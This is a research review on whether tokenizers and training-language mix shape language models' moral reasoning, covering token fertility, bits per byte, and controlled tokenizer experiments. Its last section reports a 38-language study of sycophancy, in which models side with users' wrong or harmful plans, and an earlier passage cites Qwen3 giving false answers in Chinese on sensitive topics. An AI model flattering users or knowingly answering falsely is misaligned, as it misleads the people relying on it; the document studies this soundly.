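# Whether tokenizers and pretraining language mix shape a language model's moral and emotional reasoning

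## How tokenizers and training languages could affect moral judgement

People ask large language models moral questions in dozens of languages, and the answers do not always agree. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) describe a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The model's verdict went against the parents in English but in their favour in a standard Chinese translation.

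The parents behaved the same way in both versions, so the difference has to come from the language or from what the model has learned about it. Two obvious possible causes lie in how developers build these models. Models read text as tokens, short chunks that fit some languages much better than others, and they learn from collections of text that usually contain far more English than any other language. The question is whether either fact changes how a model represents and reasons about values, emotions and harms in different languages. This resembles linguistic relativity, an older thesis linked with Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, which holds that the language people speak affects how they think.

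### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes as one symbol. The tokenizer is the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens, and developers usually build it from a sample of text before they train the model. The model receives each token as a number, which points to a vector, a long list of values that training adjusts.

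Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often well over 100,000 entries.

Suppose the sample contains only the words *harm* (six times), *harms* (three times), *arm* (four times) and *art* (once). The most frequent pair is *a* + *r*, which occurs 14 times, so the first merge creates *ar*. The next merge joins *ar* + *m* (13 occurrences) into *arm*, and the third joins *h* + *arm* (nine occurrences) into *harm*. If merging stops there, the tokenizer encodes *harm* as one token and *harms* as two, *harm* and *s*. It splits a new word such as *warm* into *w* and *arm*, although warmth has nothing to do with arms, because merges depend only on frequency. The Spanish word for harm, *daño*, matches no merge and stays in its smallest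 pieces. With a Spanish sample, the tokenizer would have merged *daño* and left *harm* in pieces.

Most tokenizers split text at spaces and punctuation before they do any merging. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) explain in *TokSuite*, merges cannot cross those splits, so even a pair as common as "New York" normally stays two tokens.

Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, because bytes can encode any script. An English letter takes one byte, while a character of Odia, an Indian language with its own script, takes three. In *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, Shravan (2026) found that none of the 131,000 entries in Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral, were for the Odia script, so every Odia character takes three tokens. Tekken needed 99 tokens for a six-word Odia sentence, while Shravan's own tokenizer, which is the same size but has 725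 entries for the script, needed 21. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Apertus still use Tekken.

### Measuring how well a tokenizer fits a language

The usual measure is fertility, the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word of a language:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages, using both the company's previous tokenizer and the one introduced with GPT‑4o. The fertilities below are these counts divided by the number of space-separated words in the greeting.

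| Language | Words between spaces | Tokens, old | Tokens, new | Fertility, old | Fertility, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 27 | 24 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Gujarati | 16 | 145 | 33 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Chinese | 1 | 34 | 24 | 34 | 24 |

The English figures are a little high because the greeting contains a lot of punctuation and a product name. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports an average fertility of 1.23 for English on ordinary news text across six tokenizers. Greek ranged from 2.29 with one tokenizer to 5.73 with another. Fertility therefore depends on both the language and the tokenizer, so a statement like "Greek has high fertility" is incomplete unless it specifies the tokenizer.

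The Chinese row is deliberately absurd. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so the whole greeting counts as one word. Counting its 34 characters and punctuation marks instead lowers fertility under the new tokenizer from 24 to 0.7. Published figures diverge in the same way. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) reports that Chinese has the highest fertility of the languages it compares, while *Tokka-Bench* (2026), which counts tokens per character, gives 0.67 for Chinese with one recent tokenizer and 0.37 for Thai with another. None of these numbers should be ranked alongside English. The same problem affects Japanese, Lao, Khmer, Burmese and Tibetan and, to a lesser degree, languages that use spaces. Finnish and Zulu express in one word what English expresses in several, so a high token count per word partly reflects long words.

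Comparing token counts for the same sentence in two languages avoids this problem. In the greeting, Gujarati used 5.4 times as many tokens as English under the old tokenizer and 1.4 times as many under the new one, while Chinese now uses exactly as many as English. For Burmese, *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports 11.62 times the English count with Llama 3's tokenizer, and 1.21 times after adding Burmese merges and fixing the rule that splits text before merging. The script stayed the same, so the high count came from the tokenizer.

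Some authors reach a similar figure by dividing one language's fertility (tokens per word) by another's. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) divides Amharic's 8.97 tokens per word by English's 1.22 and interprets the result to mean that Amharic speakers need 7.36 times as many tokens for the same meaning. This interpretation holds only if both versions of a text contain the same number of words. Counting the tokens in each version directly avoids that assumption.

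Token counts describe the tokenizer and leave open how well a model predicts the language. For that, researchers need a score that does not depend on where the cuts fall. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in bits. Imagine two models reading the same 100-byte sentence. One gets it as 25 tokens and loses 4 bits on each; the other gets it as 50 tokens and loses 2 bits on each. Per token the second looks twice as good, yet both lost 100 bits on the same text. Bits per byte corrects for this:

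bits per byte = total loss in bits over all tokens ÷ number of bytes in the text

Both models score 1.0 bits per byte, where lower is better. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, use bits per byte as their main measure for comparing tokenizers within one language. Across languages the measure is again misleading, because the same loss is divided among more bytes in a script that takes three bytes per letter. For those comparisons, they consider bits per parallel sentence fairer.

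### What the model learns from

A model's pretraining mix is the proportion of each source and language in the text it first learns to predict. Meister and colleagues, who document their mix fully, trained 1.27-billion-parameter research models on 25 gigabytes of text. Of this, 36.9% was English, 18.1% Russian, 1.4% German, 1.3% Chinese and less than 0.1% Tamil, while mathematics and computer code made up nearly 30%. *TokEval* (2026) describes the same composition, reports 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, and presents this imbalance as an imitation of real datasets. Altıntaş and colleagues chose a more even mix for the 14 models of *TokSuite*: 40% English and 15% each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

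A language's share of the pretraining mix does not show how much text in that language the mix contains. In one set of experiments in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), German falls from 5.5% of the mix to 2.7% while the amount of German text stays at about 6.2 billion tokens, because only the amount of English increases. Shares measured in tokens, as in *TokSuite*, can also mislead because a token can stand for one byte or a whole word. An equal share of tokens therefore means less text for a language that the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces.

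For many widely used models, nobody outside the company that built them knows the mix of training languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had no access to its training data, so they estimated the mix from each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They expect this estimate to understate the amount of Chinese.

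After pretraining, developers post-train a model by showing it examples of good replies to instructions or by rewarding the replies that human or automated raters prefer. This shapes how the model answers, including much of what users experience as its moral manner, such as its warnings and refusals. The mix of languages in the post-training examples may differ from the mix in the pretraining text.

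### Four routes to a different verdict

Comparing verdicts alone reveals little about the considerations behind them, so researchers often describe those considerations using moral foundations, a psychological scheme that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Li and colleagues use a newer version with six kinds, which divides fairness into equality (the same for everyone) and proportionality (to each what they deserve). *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses a word list, a moral foundations dictionary in each target language, to score the explanations that models write, and finds that the strength of the different values varies by language. Such scores need care, because a dictionary that covers Hindi less fully than English would produce a difference even between equivalent explanations. Li and colleagues, who had language models rate the dilemmas,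 treat their scores as a way of coding content and don't claim to measure a trait.

Differences of this kind could arise by four routes.

**Word-splitting.** Splitting words into many pieces might weaken the concepts built from them, though some splits help. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that splitting *dogs* into *dog* and *s* lets a model reuse what it has learned about *dog*. Other splits look far less useful. Ovcharov shows that Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer splits the Ukrainian word for responsibility, *vidpovidalnist*, into four pieces (*vid*, *povi*, *dal*, *nist*), while Qwen3's splits it into nine, several of them single letters. A model has to combine those nine pieces before it can reason about the word, and each piece also appears in many unrelated words. If this matters for moral judgement, changing only the tokenizer should change verdicts, most of all in dilemmas whose key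 words split into the most pieces. A better tokenizer vocabulary for Odia should help even without more Odia text. The errors would probably be scattered rather than lean consistently one way, because nothing in the mechanism favours one moral outlook over another.

People write about parents, debts and promises differently in different places, and a model trained to predict Chinese text may learn the norms in that text along with the grammar. If so, its moral judgements in a language should lean consistently toward those that surveys find among the language's speakers. This lean should persist when the tokenizer changes, shift when the pretraining mix changes, and be clearest in languages with plenty of text, because a model needs a lot of text to learn norms. Languages correspond only loosely to cultures, however. Spanish text comes from both Madrid and Lima, and a translated novel keeps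 the norms of the original.

**English concepts.** A model may turn what it reads into concepts learned mostly from English, reason with those, and put the result back into the user's language. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier findings that the middle layers of English-centred models often align other languages with English, though they also cite findings of less sharing between languages. If models reason this way, their moral verdicts should hardly vary by language, and where they differ from local opinion, they should lean towards the opinions of English speakers. Chinese is a good test because there is a great deal of Chinese text, so the route through norms predicts a clear difference from English, while the route through English concepts predicts almost none.

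**Uneven post-training.** Developers may have taught the model how to handle a sensitive question in English and a few other languages, but not in the rest. If so, the gap between languages should be absent or quite different in the same model before post-training. It should be widest in what post-training targets, such as refusals and tone, and post-training examples in the neglected language should narrow it without new pretraining text. Post-training can also treat one language differently from the others. Yoo and colleagues cite a finding that Qwen3 models refuse or give false answers when asked in Chinese about politically sensitive matters, even though they still hold the correct information.

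Several of these could operate at once, in different strengths for different languages.

### Why language share blurs the picture

The effects of tokenization, pretraining and post-training are hard to separate because languages rarely differ in only one of them. A language with little text on the web contributes few merges when developers build the tokenizer, so it tends to have high fertility, meaning more tokens per word. The model also trains on less text in that language and handles it less well. The language is likely to have fewer paying users and available raters too, so it tends to receive less post-training. Odd moral verdicts in such a language could come from any of the three.

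Yoo and colleagues measured how tokenization and training language relate to a model's internal representations, though they did not study morality. In each of 31 languages, they independently identified the direction inside Qwen3-32B that separates its ordinary assistant behaviour from playing a character, then compared it with the English direction. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean the directions were the same. The similarity was 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili. Similarity rose with a language's share of the web (a rank correlation of 0.774) and fell with fertility, which they measured in tokens per character (−0.875). Both associations remained significant when the two factors were included in one regression, with coefficients of 0.485 for share and −0.429 for fertility. For the length of the direction, which they also measured, only web share kept a significant association.

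The first result does not establish that word-splitting has an effect of its own. The authors measured fertility exactly, on the tokenizer Qwen3 uses, but they could not see the training mix and used web share as a rough substitute. Developers commonly build a tokenizer from text resembling the training data, so fertility may carry information about the true mix that web share misses. The regression would then attribute some of the training mix's effect to fertility. Competence also varied along with fertility and web share. The model fully took on the requested character in 82% of responses in well-resourced languages and in 38% in poorly resourced ones.

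In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relate fertility to test accuracy in African languages, but they state that they do not separate fertility from the availability of training data. Meister and colleagues could not separate the effect of script from that of data share, because many of the languages with the smallest shares in the mix they used, including Tamil, Bengali, Hebrew and Hindi, also have their own scripts.

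Exceptions to the pattern can therefore help separate the effects of word-splitting from those of scarce text. Hausa has far less text online than Finnish, yet Somide measured 1.64 tokens per word for it with GPT-5's tokenizer, while Finnish stays above 2.6 in all six tokenizers that Ovcharov tested. The damage should be greater in Finnish if word-splitting causes it, and in Hausa if scarcity of text does. Chinese is a different kind of exception, because its share of the web is among the largest in the study by Yoo and colleagues, but its similarity to English was only 0.62, the lowest of any well-resourced language. Scarcity is unlikely to explain that, but norms in Chinese text or post-training specific to Chinese could. The post-training explanation is closer to the one Yoo and colleagues suggest.

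### A change in values or a loss of competence

A model may give clearly different verdicts in two languages because it misreads some of the text, even if its values stay the same. Suppose a model condemns the main character in 60 of 100 dilemmas when it reads them in English. In a second language, it misreads 20 of them, 12 where it condemned the character in English and eight where it approved, and its verdicts on those 20 are effectively random. If half of them change, six flip to approval and four to condemnation. The flip rate, which is the share of items whose verdict changes when only the language does, is then 10%, but the number of condemnations falls only from 60 to 58. A real shift towards leniency could produce the same flip rate with all ten verdicts changing to approval, leaving 50 condemnations.

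The direction of the shift is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence. If the model answers "nobody did wrong" whenever it fails to follow a dilemma, all 12 of the misread condemnations turn into approvals and condemnations fall to 48. The model then looks more forgiving in the second language when it has only understood less. A poor translation of the dilemma could have the same effect.

Researchers can test whether confusion explains a model's verdicts by asking it, in the same language as the dilemma, who did what in the story. They can also reword each dilemma within one language to see how often the verdict changes even when the language doesn't. If the model answers the questions correctly and its verdicts still tend the same way across rewordings, confusion is a much less likely explanation.

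## Experiments that change only the tokenizer

The clearest tests of tokenizers compare results within one language, because so much else varies between languages. Researchers train several models on the same text, each with a different tokenizer, and measure how well each one handles a language such as Tamil. Any difference should come from the tokenizer, apart from small differences due to random starting points.

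Two recent large-scale studies change only the tokenizer. They test the earlier steps through which tokenization would have to affect a model's moral judgments, but neither includes moral questions.

### Fifty-four tokenizers in 31 languages

Meister and colleagues trained 123 models. The main comparison uses 54 of them, each with a different tokenizer but the same size and the same budget of about 9.2 billion training tokens. The rest are repeats, smaller versions and models for follow-up experiments. The team built 52 of the tokenizers and took the other two from Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo. All 54 tokenizers have about 128,000 entries, but they differ in the algorithm that picks the entries, the rule that splits text before merging, the way they encode characters, and the text used to train them.

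The team scored every model on the same set of sentences translated into the 31 languages of the training mix. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they retrained the models for five tokenizers with new random seeds. The variation between seeds was typically 0.0023 bits per byte for a single language. Scores varied more across the 54 tokenizers than between seeds in all 31 languages. The variation across tokenizers was largest in Chinese, with a standard deviation of 0.062 bits per byte, or about 8 bits for an average Chinese sentence.

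No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 came first for at least one. A developer who picks a tokenizer by its average score therefore compromises between languages.

### Why language explains 99.4% of the variance

Across every combination of tokenizer and language in the study, language accounts for 99.4% of the variance in bits per byte. That leaves 0.6% for the tokenizer and anything else that varies within a language, so the tokenizer's effect seems trivial by this measure.

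But bits per byte isn't comparable between scripts, because sentences take different numbers of bytes. In the test set, the average sentence takes 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. Suppose a model predicts Chinese and Bengali equally well, needing 150 bits for the average sentence in each. It scores 150 ÷ 124 = 1.21 bits per byte in Chinese and 150 ÷ 356 = 0.42 in Bengali. Now suppose one tokenizer raises both scores by 0.03 and another lowers both by 0.03, a large effect by this study's standards. Language still accounts for 99.4% of the variance in these four invented scores, entirely because Chinese and Bengali sentences take different numbers of bytes.

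The real figure mixes this artefact with true differences in how well the models predict each language, and we cannot separate the two from the percentage alone. The figure also depends on which languages are sampled. Adding more scripts would raise it, and keeping only Spanish, Italian and Portuguese would probably lower it, even if every tokenizer worked just as well as before. Meister and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the tokenizers within each language.

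### Languages with little text are more sensitive

The choice of tokenizer mattered more for languages with a smaller share of the training text. The rank correlation between a language's share and the spread of its scores across tokenizers was −0.52 in bits per byte and −0.54 in bits per sentence. Without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words, the bits-per-byte correlation was −0.69. Chinese was the most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer in bits per byte, but Bengali and Tamil were more sensitive than Chinese in bits per sentence.

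Part of the wider spread for languages with small shares may be noise, because their scores also vary more between random starting points. Script is another possible cause. Whether a language uses the Latin alphabet explains 17% of the variation in spread, while the logarithm of its share explains 8%, but neither estimate is stable across analyses.

A more direct test leaves a language out of the tokenizer's training text but keeps it in the model's. The team built tokenizers from English alone, from the six languages with the largest shares, from 21 languages and from all 31. Leaving a language out made the model predict it worse in all 31 cases. The penalty was largest for Chinese, at 0.264 bits per byte (about 33 bits per sentence), followed by Korean at 0.088 bits per byte. It tended to be larger for languages with smaller shares, but that correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant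 without further controls.

Part of the penalty arises because a tokenizer that wasn't trained on a language splits its text into more tokens. With a fixed number of training tokens, the model then trains on less text in that language, typically 82% as much. Including the smaller languages did little harm to the larger ones, however. Moving from the six-language tokenizer to the 31-language one improved prediction in 30 languages, and prediction in English changed by less than it varied between random seeds.

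### When extra vocabulary makes prediction worse

Meister and colleagues tried two ways of giving languages like Tamil more room in the tokenizer, and performance in the low-resource languages got worse both times. This is the opposite of what we would expect if leaving Tamil out does harm.

The first experiment gave the 30 languages other than English equal weight in the tokenizer's training text. In all five configurations tested, average bits per byte rose for the 15 languages with the smallest original weights. The second reversed the usual order, giving the languages with the least model training text the largest shares of the tokenizer's training text. Tamil received the largest share and needed only 38% as many tokens per word as before, but its score worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than any other language's.

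Repetition accounts for about half of this. The models in the main study were trained on their documents two to three times, and when the team used a larger collection with no repeats, Tamil's loss fell to 0.139. The models were also trained on fewer Tamil tokens, since each token now covered more text, but matching the number of tokens still left a gap of 0.233 between the two tokenizers. Rare new vocabulary entries could explain at most 13.6% of the rise. The team suspects that long, specialised tokens appear in too few contexts for the model to learn them well, especially when the training data repeats those contexts, but their experiments do not isolate that cause.

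Here the tokenizer split Tamil words into far fewer pieces and the model had slightly more Tamil text to learn from, but the model still predicted Tamil worse. This goes against the prediction from the word-splitting route that a better vocabulary for a neglected language should help even without more text in that language. Across the main 54 tokenizers, fewer tokens per word usually went with better prediction within a language, but in Tamil the relationship was reversed. A model seems to need enough text in a language to benefit from new vocabulary entries, and neglected languages lack that text.

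### Fourteen models with borrowed tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues took 14 existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and trained a new model of about a billion parameters with each. The models all had the same architecture and were trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. When two tokenizers shared an entry, their models started with the same vector for it.

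The team then wrote 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France or the number of legs on a cow, and native speakers translated them into the other four languages. They chose questions that most of the models could answer, because they wanted to see what happened when the wording or spelling changed. Native speakers produced versions with typing errors, missing accents, dialect words, the wrong keyboard and so on. With separate sets for mathematics and science, the benchmark has nearly 5,000 items. The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

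relative drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on clean questions

Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week led six of the 14 models to answer incorrectly. Noise such as typos and stray spaces lowered accuracy by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Writing Chinese in Latin letters lowered accuracy by 60%, and writing Farsi that way lowered it by 55%.

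The most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with only 32,000 entries, all learned from English. The table compares this model with five others from the same experiment. Rows are labeled by tokenizer, so "Qwen3" means the new model with Qwen3's tokenizer, not Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

| Tokenizer | Entries | Tokens per Farsi word | Correct, clean Farsi questions | Correct, all clean questions | Average relative drop |
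|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 256,008 | 1.36 | 80% | 86% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 1.94 | 75% | 87% | 26% |
| Qwen3 | 151,646 | 2.45 | 85% | 88% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 4.91 | 78% | 84% | 25% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 7.72 | 78% | 80% | 22% |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 7.74 | 70% | 76% | 17% |

TokenMonster's lead is smaller than it looks because its model had the lowest accuracy of all 14 on clean questions, so it had less accuracy to lose. Multiplying the averages roughly estimates each model's accuracy on altered text. TokenMonster's model falls from 76% to about 63%, a 17% relative drop, while Qwen3's falls from 88% to about 65%, a 26% relative drop. The estimates for all 14 models are between 62% and 67%.

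Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that the TokenMonster model is robust because its tokenizer represents words more consistently. Many tokenizers have separate entries for *hello* with and without a space before it, and more for the capitalised forms, whereas TokenMonster limits the number of token sequences that can stand for the same word. They offer this as speculation, since the borrowed tokenizers differ in many respects at once. Learning from English alone is probably not the reason, because GPT-2's tokenizer is also English-only and its model was not unusually robust.

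The Farsi columns are better evidence about concepts. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily down the table, as it should if cutting words into many pieces made them hard to understand. The ByT5 model, which read Farsi in nearly eight tokens per word, answered as many clean questions correctly as the average model, and more than the Llama 3.2 model, which used fewer than two tokens per word. With 40 questions, each answer is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small gaps mean little. The team had also picked questions that most models could answer. Still, a model could learn concepts such as "cow" and "capital city" despite heavy splitting.

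### Models that read bytes

ByT5 treats each byte as a token and uses no merges, so word frequencies in any language don't affect how it splits text. If merges learned mostly from English distort concepts in other languages, a byte-level model should avoid that distortion.

The byte-level model lost only 4% of its accuracy when the English questions contained spelling and grammar mistakes, against an average of 11%, and overall it was about as robust as three of the models with learned vocabularies. On clean questions it was the second weakest, but that result is hard to interpret because the models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, not equal amounts of text. Since a byte is a very short token, 100 billion tokens gave this model only 100 gigabytes of text, less than half as much as any other model in the set.

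Sentence length in bytes also varies by language. A Farsi sentence takes 1.72 times as many bytes as its English equivalent, while the Chinese equivalent takes slightly fewer than the English. A model that reads bytes avoids a tokenizer's choices about where to split text, but a language's script still affects how many bytes its sentences take.

### From predicting text to making judgements

Besides measuring bits per byte, Meister and colleagues tested grammar by having each model choose between a correct sentence and a faulty one. The choice of tokenizer affected scores more than the random seed did in 21 of 24 languages. They also tested inference, which meant judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many models barely beat guessing, which gives 33.3%. The best score in Arabic was 35.5%. On a reading comprehension test with four options, where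 guessing gives 25%, 27 of the models averaged between 23% and 27%.

A model that cannot answer a question about a short passage also cannot follow a dilemma about a pregnant girlfriend and a paternity test. Its verdicts would be close to random with any tokenizer, so a null result would not show whether the tokenizer affects moral reasoning.

Better prediction of text did not reliably bring better answers. Across the 54 models, those that predicted text better also did better at picking the likelier cause or effect of an everyday event (a rank correlation of −0.52, negative because lower bits per byte means better prediction). The link was weaker for inference (−0.31), and there was essentially no link for the general-knowledge questions that Altıntaş and colleagues wrote (−0.05). These are small models working near the limit of what they can do, and larger ones might show a clearer pattern.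 But if a tokenizer makes a model's prediction of Tamil worse by 0.1 bits per byte, we cannot simply convert that into a number of changed moral verdicts.

### Replacing a tokenizer and testing sentiment

The closest anyone has come to testing emotion this way is sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a text such as a film review as positive or negative. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020), an older experiment with BERT models, included this task. BERT models learn by filling in hidden words, and researchers then train them further on labelled examples of a task.

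Multilingual BERT covers 104 languages with one shared vocabulary. The team trained two new models each for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, one with a tokenizer made for that language and one with multilingual BERT's tokenizer. Both models for a language were trained on the same Wikipedia text. In the four languages with sentiment data, the dedicated tokenizer raised average accuracy from 90.6% to 91.9%. Turkish gained most, from 84.8% to 87.0%, while Arabic gained only 0.1 points. The gain was larger in question answering, where the average share of exact answers rose from 64.1% to 67.3%.

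They also replaced the tokenizer of the finished multilingual model. They kept the body of the network fixed and retrained only the vectors that represent tokens, once with the dedicated tokenizer and once, as a control, with the original. Average sentiment accuracy was 90.9% with the new tokenizer and 90.7% with the old. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points in Korean and fell by 0.8 in Turkish. The tokenizer therefore had some effect on sentiment accuracy when a model was trained with it from the start, but almost none on average when it was swapped in afterwards.

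Labelling a review is much simpler than emotional reasoning. The models had labelled examples in the same language to learn from, and they only had to decide whether the reviewer liked the product. Rust and colleagues report accuracy, which does not show whether the extra mistakes favoured positive or negative labels. *Effect of tokenization granularity for Turkish large language models* also includes sentiment labelling among its tests of Turkish BERT models with different tokenizers, and similar work on Turkish has added hate speech detection, which is also a labelling task.

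No published study appears to have tested moral judgement, or emotion beyond such labels, on models that differ only in their tokenizer or on byte-level models matched with ordinary ones.

### What word-splitting can still explain

Experiments support the first step of the word-splitting route. Changing only the tokenizer changes how well a model predicts a language, probably most in languages with little training text, and how well it handles misspelt or unusual text. A tokenizer could therefore alter moral verdicts by making a model misread the dilemma. This is most plausible for messages in a form that is rare in its training data, such as Farsi typed in Latin letters, and less plausible for the clean translations that researchers normally use.

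The idea that splitting a word into more pieces weakens the model's concept of it has less support. The model did worse in Tamil when the tokenizer split words into fewer pieces, and it did adequately in Farsi with nearly eight pieces per word. Supporters of this idea would need to specify which kinds of splitting do harm. Inconsistent splitting is one candidate, since a model may fail to connect two spellings of a word that share no tokens.

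These experiments provide no evidence that a tokenizer shifts a model towards one set of values, but none of them tested for this.

A direct test could readily start with the 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues have released. Their question format would suit short moral items, in which the model chooses "wrong" or "acceptable" to complete a sentence about, say, reading a friend's letters. The experiment would need repeated runs from different starting points to measure how often verdicts change by chance. It would also have to control the amount of text. With a fixed budget of tokens, a tokenizer that packs more Farsi into each token means the model is trained on more Farsi text, including whatever norms it contains. These 14 models were trained on between 100 and 477 gigabytes of text, so a difference in their verdicts could come from that text as easily as from how their tokenizers split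 the words.

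## Studies that link heavy word-splitting to errors and harmful agreement

The controlled experiments do not test moral questions. Most evidence that heavy word-splitting damages a model's judgement comes from studies of finished models, which measure fertility in many languages and check whether the models do worse where it is higher. These studies cover larger models than the experiments do and include tasks closer to moral judgement, such as whether a model goes along with a user's bad idea. Their main weakness is that high fertility and scarce training text usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

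### Wrong answers in African languages

Lundin and colleagues used 9,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages, covering five subjects from elementary mathematics to international law. For each of ten models and each subject, they fitted a straight line predicting accuracy from fertility. In all 50 lines, accuracy falls as fertility rises. Twenty-four of the slopes are statistically significant, and 12 remain so after correcting for multiple tests.

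Among those 12, each extra token per word is associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. Accuracy falls most steeply for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on global facts hardly changes with fertility, and no result for that subject remains significant after the correction.

Fifty out of fifty is weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be, because the models all answered the same questions in the same languages. Their tokenizers tend to handle the same languages poorly, so one such language can pull down many lines at once. Lundin and colleagues also caution that the lost accuracy may come from the tokenizer, from scarce data or from both.

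Two of the models tested, DeepSeek V3 and R1, share a base model and a tokenizer, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before it answers. V3's average score in the African languages is 34.4 points below its English score, while R1's is 22.9 points below. On microeconomics, an extra token per word is associated with a drop of 15.7 points for V3 and 8.8 for R1. Later training apparently removed part of the penalty, even though the tokenizer still split words into just as many pieces.

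Another approach is to compare models within one language. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, asked seven models to identify the outcomes of 273 court cases. Qwen3 235B uses 3.89 tokens per word on such text, while Llama 4 Maverick uses 2.43. Yet Qwen3 got 93.8% right and Llama 91.2%, a difference within the margin of error. A smaller Qwen3 model with the same tokenizer got 86.8%. These models differ in many ways besides their tokenizers, but the number of tokens per word does not determine their ranking.

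### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing values. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong or plans something harmful. Each prompt in the test states an opinion and invites agreement. In one prompt, a user has started eating only meat and suggests that plants are mostly toxic. The researchers supply two replies, one that agrees and one that points to the evidence for eating plants. They compute the probability the model assigns to each reply, without having it write its own, and count the choice as sycophantic if the agreeing reply is more probable.

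The team tested six models on 150 prompts for each of 33 topics in each of 38 languages, which gives 1,128,600 choices. They sorted the languages into 19 high-resource, 14 low-resource and five "zero-shot" languages. They describe the zero-shot languages (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) as virtually absent from the usual instruction training. The table gives the share of choices in which each model preferred to agree.

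| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model agreed more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, did about as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones, but both did worse in the zero-shot ones.

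The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was similar on serious and neutral topics. For Mistral 7B, it was 28.8 points on the four most serious topics (illegal activities, substance use, revenge and mental health treatment) and 29.0 points on neutral ones such as diet and entertainment. The two gaps differed most for Sarvam-M, at 40.9 points on the serious topics and 34.6 on the neutral ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on the most serious topics.

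The equal gaps could also have a simpler explanation, that the models understood less. If a model cannot follow a prompt and neither reply has a built-in advantage, it will pick the agreeing one half the time. All six models agreed in well under half of cases in high-resource languages, so confusion alone would push their rates up towards 50% for both diets and crimes. Qwen 2.5's rate would rise from 26.3% to 45.2%, as it did, if the model guessed on four-fifths of the items and judged the rest as before.

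However, unbiased guessing cannot explain all of the results. Three models went above 50% in the zero-shot group, and several passed 70% on the most serious topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. The translations, the researchers' scoring or a real tendency in the models must have tilted those choices towards agreement.

The team machine-translated the prompts and replies, using three systems for different languages. Two volunteers per language then checked whether the translations kept the meaning. They gave the same rating 90.2% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how many translations they approved.

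### The evidence that fertility is the cause

Shah and colleagues argue that heavy splitting weakens the meaning a model extracts from a text, so its trained refusals fail to trigger and it defaults to agreeing. Their direct evidence is a set of appendix plots that compare fertility with sycophancy. They describe strong positive correlations for the general-purpose models and report no such pattern for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, but give no coefficients in the text or tables.

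The fertility measure is unreliable here. The team counted tokens per space-separated word, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages, don't consistently put spaces between words. Their "fertility" is closer to the number of tokens per phrase, which makes it look very high in languages where sycophancy is also high. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have the same problem, but they are in the high-resource group, where inflated fertility would weaken the correlation. Without a better measure, we can't tell how strong the true relationship is.

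The study also includes a regression that predicts each language's sycophancy rate from its resource group, language family and script, but not from fertility. Adding family and script to the resource group raises the share of variance explained by between 0.175 and 0.312, depending on the model. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that structural features of languages matter.

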